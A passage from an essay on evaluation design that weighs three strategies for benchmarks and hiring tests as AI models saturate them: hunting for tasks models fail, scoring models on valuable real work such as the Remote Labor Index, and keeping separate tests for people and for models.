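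Few companies hire that many people for similar jobs in a year. If a company hires only the top scorers, the scores of the people it can follow will also be too similar for it to learn much. And the aided test would measure how well people worked with a model that the company would probably have replaced by the end of the year.

### Three strategies

Some setters will keep looking for tasks that models cannot do. Kiela and colleagues argued that a high average score can hide a serious weakness, and that it is better for evaluators to find it than for users to. METR's evaluation-design task is a good example of a useful task of this kind, because success would mean that models could do more of the work of AI research. The search is less useful when a setter accepts any task that models fail.

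Others prefer to base benchmarks on valuable work and accept that each one will saturate. If a model completes 95% of a company's routine fixes, the company can use it, even if three rival models do equally well. Scores on real projects are also easy to interpret. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but these made up only $1,720 of the $143,991 total value, or 1.2%, because it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. This approach requires a steady supply of new projects and human graders. A buyer choosing among several models near 95% would have to compare something else, such as cost or how much of their work needs correcting.

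The remaining strategy is to use separate tests for people and models, so that no problem has to meet all three conditions. In the invented pool, a supervised exam could use the 40 realistic problems that people solve in time, even in the third year. An evaluator of models could use the ten realistic problems that the model still fails, nine of which take people too long for an exam. Advent of Code reserves its puzzles for people, but doesn't supervise those who solve them.

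Separate tests make the most sense for contests and schools, which want to know what a person can do alone. They are less useful to an employer who sends out a take-home test and lets candidates use AI. That employer still needs realistic problems that a good candidate can solve in a few hours and a model cannot, and only one such problem is left in the third year of the illustration.
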